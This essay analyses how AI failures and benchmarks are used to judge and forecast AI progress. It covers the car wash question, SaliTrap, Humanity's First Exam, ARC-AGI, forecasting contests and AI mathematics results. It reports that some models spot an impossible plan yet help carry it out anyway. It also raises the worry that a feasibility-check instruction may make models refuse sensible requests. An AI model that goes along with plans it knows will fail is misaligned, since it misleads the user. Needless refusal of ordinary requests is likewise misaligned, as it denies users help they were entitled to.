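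This criticism applies to only some of the claims made in August 2025. The literal claim that AI has stopped improving requires only a ranking of models from worse to better, and it was false because later models beat GPT-5 on the same tests. But anyone who claims that AI won't get *much* better, or that progress is accelerating, has to name a unit of measurement, such as the share of a company's tasks that an agent finishes without help.

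A trend can also be useful even if its unit isn't a true measure of capability. The time-horizon trend METR published in March 2025 gave a fair idea of how GPT-5 would do on METR's tasks five months later.

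## The car wash question and Humanity's First Exam

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four told him to walk, even though he needed the car there to wash it. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour time horizon.

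### One question, 53 models

Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for building with them, soon tested the question more thoroughly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that the company asked 53 models to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive", the right answer. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right.

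A single try was a poor guide to whether a model could reliably answer the question. Perplexity's Sonar was among the 11 models that got it right the first time, but it failed all ten repeats. Its one correct answer rested on a nonsensical argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Ten tries also leave some room for luck, since a model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of being right ten times in a row.

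Opper also gave 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this beat 48 of the 53 models, but seven models did better than 71.5% in the ten-try test, so the correct number is 46. Some people may have clicked without reading. Still, more than a quarter got it wrong, which is a lot for a question that became famous because the answer seemed obvious. People on social media usually saw the question next to a chatbot's wrong answer, which makes the catch much easier to spot.

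The article concludes that developers can reduce such errors by giving models better context, which Opper sells. But the company published the data from every run, and the counts don't depend on its explanation of the errors.

Newer models did not always do better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten and Gemini 3 Pro all ten times. But OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. Anyone who used this question to track OpenAI's progress would have concluded that its models were getting worse. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models that had struck Willison as an inflection point in programming, both failed all ten times. Opper used each provider's default settings, which can differ in how much reasoning they allow, and this may explain some of the odd results.

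### Stating the goal first

Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that Jo's interview-coaching product answered the car wash question correctly when ordinary chatbots didn't, and tried to find out which part of the product's instructions made the difference. Jo tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times with each set of instructions, using a version of the question in which the car wash is 100 meters away.

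| Instructions given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus a four-step reasoning method | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus the method and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The four-step method, known as STAR, comes from job interviews. The model had to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In all 17 correct answers, it described the task as mainly about the car, such as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there. A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so once it has written that the car must go to the car wash, it is unlikely to continue with "walk". The method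 made the model write down the purpose of the trip before choosing how to travel, but added no information.

This also explains why the facts about the user helped less. The model had the information that the car was in the driveway, but nothing made it use that information before it responded to the short distance.

In Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same short instructions. Jo then put the four steps inside the coaching product's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, and the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The longer instructions included one to lead with specifics, so the model tended to answer before it reasoned. In one case it wrote "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps and correctly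 noted that the car had to be at the car wash.

These are small studies of a single question, but they show that Sonnet 4.5, which never gave the right answer unprompted, could do so most of the time with a better prompt. They also show that one screenshot is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model can be right every time or never, depending on instructions the reader may not see.

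### SaliTrap

By the summer of 2026 the car wash question was useless as a test, because developers could train their models on it. In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 new questions with the same kind of catch. In each question, the user wants help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a gas station or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The questions contain an average of six numbers, which make it look as if a calculation is needed.

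A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to carry out the plan. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions, and eight of the 12 passed fewer than 30%. Models did worse on questions with more numbers in them.

A model fails a question if it notices the problem but helps with the plan anyway, or if it notices only after starting the calculation. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed 27.1% of the questions, but in another 44.0% it recognized the problem early and still went along with the plan. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the problem, but that figure leaves out the questions on which it recognized the problem and refused. With those included, it went along with the plan in about 56% of the cases where it noticed the problem, which is still a serious fault in an assistant.

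Wu and colleagues conclude that models usually have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. To test this, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed a problem but complied anyway, and asked about them again in other ways. The models handled more than 90% of these cases correctly when told about the trap or asked about the underlying fact without the story around it. However, the models had already shown that they knew about the problem in all these cases. The experiment didn't cover answers that raised no objection, where a lack of knowledge is most likely.

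A second experiment tested only two models, but on the whole benchmark. Instructing them to check first whether the task was feasible raised both models' scores substantially. Like Jo's result, this fits the idea that the models already had the knowledge. But every question in SaliTrap contains an impossible plan, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. When people warned GPT-3 about nonsense questions in 2022, it also began to reject some sensible ones. A fair test of the instruction would include ordinary requests and count how often the model wrongly refuses them.

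### What a set of failures can measure

SaliTrap consists of adversarially selected questions, so the 54.8% does not mean that Claude Opus 4.7 gives bad advice on nearly half of everyday questions. A pool of four models tried each candidate question. If a model failed a natural-sounding candidate, the question could go into the benchmark. If the model passed, another model rewrote the question to hide the catch better, and the process began again. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use.

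Suppose one model fails one everyday question in 100 and another fails one in 10,000. A tester needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 failures from the first model and about 10 million to collect as many from the second. If the tester keeps only the failures, the two sets look alike, and each model scores close to zero on its own set. Neither set shows how often its model fails, because that depends on how many questions the tester discarded.

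The finished set can still be used to compare models, because they all face the same questions. These are the percentages that two pairs of successive models passed:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Missing requirement | Wrong setting | Impossible timing or biology | Invalid substitute | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 27.2 | 37.8 | 48.8 | 51.1 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 30.3 | 45.7 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
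| GPT-5.4 | March | 36.9 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 45.4 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 52.8 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 45.5 |

The newer model did better in every category. Anthropic's gain of 10.3 percentage points is too large to be luck. OpenAI's gain of 4.3 points is close to what chance could produce with this many questions, especially since up to five questions can share one original idea.

The selection probably hides some of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were in the pool of models whose failures decided which questions to keep, and their predecessors were not. This puts the newer models at a disadvantage, for the same reason that rerunning only a model's failures makes it seem to improve. The bias is less clear for Opus 4.7, because it also rewrote and judged questions while the benchmark was being built, which might have favored it.

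Two American developers improved on this skill within a couple of months, one of them clearly, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek got worse over more than a year. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, passed 23.8% of the questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, passed only 14.4%. The real decline may be larger, because R1 was also in the selection pool.

### The ceiling and the floor

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google introduced a benchmark modeled on viral AI failures. They collected absurd mistakes that people had shared widely on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge and high in "Shock Value", meaning that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to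 get it wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The name Humanity's First Exam is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The new exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

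Most benchmarks measure what Kelly and colleagues call a model's ceiling, which is what it can do in one try, or at least once in several. They wanted to measure its floor, which is what it does correctly every time, even when a question changes slightly. Models with the same average score can behave very differently. For example, two models could each answer 97% of questions correctly, but one might always fail the same 3% while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question.

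| | Right at least once in four tries | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 3% of questions | 97% | 97% |
| Fails any question 3% of the time | almost 100% | 89% |

The first model lacks some ability, so asking it again won't help. The second has the ability but is unreliable. Asking it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 97% to about 99.7%. Voting based on the same principle solved a million-move Tower of Hanoi.

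The five best models look more like the second. They all reached 100% on the exam's ceiling measure, and averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all four versions of a question. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the highest score was 92.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's own Gemini 4 Neon came third. Among the weaker models, the gap between ceiling and floor reached 80 percentage points.

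A person who shares a screenshot of GPT-6.2 Astra failing a children's puzzle and a person who replies that it got the puzzle right may both be telling the truth. A model's worst performance is what matters to anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised, because a company can't build an automated process on a step that works most of the time unless something catches the errors.

These scores have the same limitation as SaliTrap's, but it is milder because a single failure by one of five models was enough to qualify a question. The scores don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra fails easy questions in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much lower standard than everyone getting them right every time. The car wash question would have met that standard, with 71.5% of people answering correctly.

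The exam can measure the trend if Google gives the same questions to future models. It has kept 432 of them private, so developers can't easily train on them. But according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it is also running a contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes, and may use the winning questions in later versions. If new failures replace questions that models have learned to answer, scores could stay flat for years while the models improve. To avoid this, Google would have to keep reporting results on the original set.

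### ARC-AGI and the case for distant AGI

Some researchers think that failures on easy tasks do reveal something about the future. The best-known test based on this view is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can solve many of these puzzles without training. Testers usually give models the grids as rows of numbers, so success depends less on vision than on finding the rule.

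Chollet wrote in December 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of things people can, will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Others go further and argue from failures on easy tasks that AGI is a long way off. They reason that AGI would by definition handle tasks most people find easy, but the best models still fail some of them, and when developers fix one failure, another turns up. They conclude that the models lack something general and that nobody knows how to supply it.

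If testers can fill a benchmark with children's puzzles that a model sometimes fails, the model is not yet as general as a person, as this argument claims. But AGI is distant only if that gap is closing slowly, and a list of current failures doesn't measure how fast it is closing.

ARC-AGI's history provides some evidence of how quickly models improve, because many models have taken the same test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, while scores on many other benchmarks approached their maximum. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model that had been trained on some of the public puzzles scored 76%.

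Over those four years, several generations of much larger models barely improved on a fixed set of puzzles. This suggested that making models larger and training them to predict more text would not produce this skill soon, which turned out to be right. But the low scores couldn't show how soon another method would arrive. People who read them as a limit of AI, rather than of the existing method, were wrong within months of GPT-4o's result.

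A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The leading models at the time scored in the low single digits. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026. The first version had stayed difficult for models for about five years, and the second for about one. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that failures on tasks people find easy are lasting longer.

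ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People could complete all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch. A very low starting score was to be expected, since the designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A forecast should therefore be based on how the score changes after launch.

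Forecasters can also use easy failures to forecast progress by measuring how hard they are to find. If testers had to write ten questions in 2025 to find one that a leading model failed, and 1,000 in 2027, that would be strong evidence of progress, even though the published failures would look just as silly. The number of rejected entries in Google's contest could therefore be more informative than the winning entries, if Google repeats the contest under the same rules.

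### Failures that faded and failures that lasted

Trick questions in text have mostly become much less of a problem for the best models. SimpleBench is a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday physical and social situations, many of them with a catch. Its website used to say that people beat every model, with 83.7% against 81.9% for the best, Claude Fable, but the site has since crossed out that sentence. The human score comes from only nine people, so exactly when models caught up means little, but the gap has plainly closed.

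Errors in visual perception have lasted longer. They made up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Rojas reports that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%. The exam has more image questions (316) than text questions (228), but that explains only part of the difference. Per question, models made perception errors on images at least about twice as often as they made any kind of error on text.

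Vision can be improving even when it accounts for a large share of the remaining errors. Suppose a model makes 40 visual errors and 60 other errors on a test, and its successor makes 15 and 5. The visual share has risen from 40% to 75%, although the number of visual errors has fallen by more than half. The 73% shows which weakness remains, but we would need counts of visual errors from two dates to tell whether it is shrinking.

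Two other benchmarks from autumn 2026 confirm that the weakness is real. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks and sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. If every model tried every task once, about two-thirds of the attempts failed. In 53% of the failures, the model misperceived something visible in the image. In another 41%, it failed to infer something the image didn't show directly, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Faulty logic caused only 5%. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the weakness seems to come from how developers currently build these models rather than from one company's product.

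The other benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), largely avoids selecting for model failures. Its 2,876 visual questions were chosen because people could answer them easily, before anyone checked which ones models got wrong. Models still showed consistent weaknesses, so selection can't explain all the poor results on other visual tests.

How much extra reasoning helps with a failure is one clue to whether the failure will fade. Models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" when they answered at once and did much better when they spelled the word out. Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question until Jo's instructions made it state the goal. In both cases the model already had the facts it needed, and developers were getting better at training models to use them. Extra reasoning also helped a good deal with text and symbols on Humanity's First Exam, but far less with images. A model that misreads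 a picture starts from wrong facts, and further reasoning rarely corrects them.

The clue can mislead, since models still lose count of long rows of identical items in text, and reasoning hardly helps with that either. But it gives a reason to expect the visual errors to outlast the trick questions, at least until developers change how models take in images. This forecast is useful for particular kinds of work. The effect is already visible in METR's time horizons, which are far shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. A company deciding what to automate first could learn more from a model's trouble with a neon sign than from its answer to the car wash question.

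## The record of forecasters, and the case of mathematics

If famous failures lead people to underrate the pace of AI, forecasts of AI progress should mostly turn out too low. Since 2021, several groups have made forecasts with specific numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show which way the forecasts erred. The largest errors were underestimates, especially in mathematics, but some forecasts were accurate and others were too high.

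### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. The forecasters were professionals, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt scored the first year's predictions in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, produced the biggest surprise. The best model in 2021 solved 6.9% of them. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On the exam questions of MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Models did somewhat better than expected at recognizing actions in videos, but improved more slowly than expected at classifying pictures altered to fool them.

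Google published the 50.3% score on the day the forecasts came due, so a delay of one day would have made the MATH forecast look much better. The contest's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give. Neither problem explains the miss, because a separate forecast without that limit was also too low. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then.

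AI researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt had been surprised that the contest's forecasters expected more than 50% even by 2025. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that forecasters had very few results to go on, which was a reason to allow for large jumps. On an older benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

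The errors did not simply repeat themselves. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), experts did fairly well in the second year.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in the subjects covered and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. On AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

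| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because one unexpected advance in language models could raise all four, so it is fairer to count them as one or two big surprises than as four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Even allowing for this dependence, the superforecasters were much more surprised than the experts.

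The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. So a general habit of doubting new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

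Across all the questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend line. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, which favors simple formulas. The result therefore doesn't prove that a trend line beats people at forecasting AI.

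### Predictions for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

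| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
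| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Even so, the median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

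The biggest miss was on revenue, where even these enthusiasts guessed far too low, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

### Two forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, she judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

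METR's November result of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below her second. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not quite over. But so far, her forecast from a long trend has held up better than the one she made after a single striking result.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that regularly answers new questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

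The experts' longer-range forecast was stranger, because it implied a sharp slowdown. They gave an even chance that a model would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so their two medians together imply that the horizon would take roughly three years to double after 2026, when it had been doubling in months. The second question is slightly stricter because it includes tasks longer than eight hours, but that hardly accounts for the difference.

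The panel also estimated when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened by 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, an expert who held both median views would give it an even chance of happening by about 2057.

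Nobody can score those dates yet, and the people most accurate on short-term questions may not be the best long-range forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no relation to how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

### Forecasts that were too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists ten years later. In the survey about 2025, some respondents expected AI's effect on jobs to push public concern above 5%, but concern stayed below 1%.

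AI 2027, the scenario of very rapid progress, contained detailed predictions that its authors later graded. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), its measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but almost half of those predictions concerned computing power. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

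The scenario was more accurate about what using agents would be like. It predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents spread quickly, and both happened. It also predicted that social media would be "full of stories about tasks bungled in some particularly hilarious way". Some of the people who expected the fastest progress also forecast the famous failures, so those failures aren't evidence against them.

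Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a company that worked on the original forecast, tracked their estimates of when AI would outperform the best programmers at AI companies. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both moved their dates earlier, because METR's time horizon was doubling every four months. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

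Following the same people over time is useful for the same reason as giving successive models the same test. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's average forecast can change just because different people are answering.

### Other causes of forecasting errors

No study cited here shows that famous failures caused any of these errors, and none collected data on which failures the forecasters had seen. A professional forecaster who saw that the best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9% could have predicted 12.7% for the next year without being influenced by any famous failure.

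One likely cause is poor intuition about exponential growth, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls "exponential blindness". Suppose a time horizon grows from 30 minutes to an hour in seven months. Someone who expects it to gain another 30 minutes every seven months will predict a horizon of three hours 28 months later. If it keeps doubling, it will be 16 hours. The foundation's own example is a preprint that predicted a plateau in METR's trend on the day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued it. Two new models can't rule out a later plateau, however.

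A single bad input can also spoil a careful forecast. In 2020 Cotra published a report that estimated when AI would transform the world, based on how much computing power this would take. Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, writes that she got spending and the price of computing about right but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Her figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made. She had said she was least sure of this part of her forecast.

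Other mistakes were more ordinary. Epoch AI found that some of the people who guessed too low on Cybench had reasoned only that the test sounded hard, without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Forecasters made their worst misses in mathematics, which was also the subject of an embarrassing episode in 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

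Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which others had already solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the announcement "embarrassing", and Weil deleted it. Nusca (2025) concluded in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that GPT-5 was a better search engine but not the next Gauss. Bloom praised its ability to search the literature as "already useful and impressive enough".

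The announcement deserved the ridicule. Weil had made a false claim that he could have avoided by sending Bloom one message, and the episode was a good reason to wait for specialists to check a company's next claim before believing it. Critics were also right that finding a proof in the literature is no evidence of being able to invent one.

*OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2025), went further and treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But people made the blunder, by misdescribing something useful that GPT-5 had done. The episode didn't measure how well GPT-5 could solve open problems, let alone how well its successors would.

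There was better evidence at the time, including that year's steep rise in FrontierMath scores and the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad three months before Weil's post.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In February 2026, a test called First Proof posed research problems whose solutions nobody had published, so a model could not look them up. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes running a model on them while it was still in training. The model solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry an approach.

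In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the expected answer to a question Erdős asked in 1946, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) notes that Bloom, who had exposed the false claim seven months earlier, was among the mathematicians who verified this result.

In July several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, where every model had missed the hardest problem a year earlier. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results that a model had found using about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

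In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. It also reported a dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems.

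On October 6, 2026, almost exactly a year after the Erdős embarrassment, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on the same construction. A reader who heard only about the withdrawal would have learned of another AI failure in mathematics, but one that involved only 0.4% of the papers. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

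In November, AI was used in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On December 4, OpenAI published a model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

Successes, like failures, should be counted against the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model behind the October release about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them, an astonishing rate for open research problems, but produced nothing publishable on most. This rate doesn't show a trend, because no earlier model had tried the same problems. If OpenAI gave its next model the remaining problems, the result would be much better evidence of the pace of progress than a proof of another famous theorem.

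### From mathematics to everything else

People can also read too much into successes like these. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) calls the speed of progress in mathematics a "really important" reason for the change.

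He accepts that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, but argues that AI research is similar. A researcher who changes how a model is trained can measure whether the new model predicts text better, without needing a theory of why. Many advances also come from combining known ideas with great persistence, as AI does in mathematics. If AI became as good at this research as the best people, it could improve AI in general, including at tasks whose results can't be checked automatically.

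Patel also cites more direct evidence. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI is automating proof but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about results than concepts. This is a good answer if AI research consists mainly of well-defined problems. But METR found in November that models still designed AI evaluations that none of its staff considered useful, and choosing what to measure is also part of AI research.

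Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, similarly argued that before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define one that is worth improving and hard to cheat. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also admits that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor".

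*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, an essay from May, argues that OpenAI announces results in mathematics because language models work best in mathematics and coding. It compares the company to a drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight, and argues that a more generally brilliant model would have produced more lucrative examples.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 offer a small test of how far the progress extends. In January she named ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas, and in August she reviewed them in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. Progress in video games was a bit ahead, with Claude Fable finishing a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule. She couldn't find a documented case of an AI organizing a child's birthday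 party from start to finish, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

Cotra's rough impression was that, overall, the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She relied heavily on two AI models to help with the scoring, and she notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI. Still, her results suggest that progress in mathematics was a poor guide to the pace elsewhere, even though other areas were improving too.

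Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil had seen the same theorems and still gave only about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

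They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power and real-world data is roughly fixed. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that it can. The mathematics results are only indirect evidence on this, since proving a theorem requires no experiments, while testing a new training method requires running it on expensive computers.

The year's results in mathematics alone would justify moving from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds) only if they were four times as likely in a world where AI soon takes over its own development as in one where it doesn't. That is hard to believe, because companies can train models on checkable proofs in either world.

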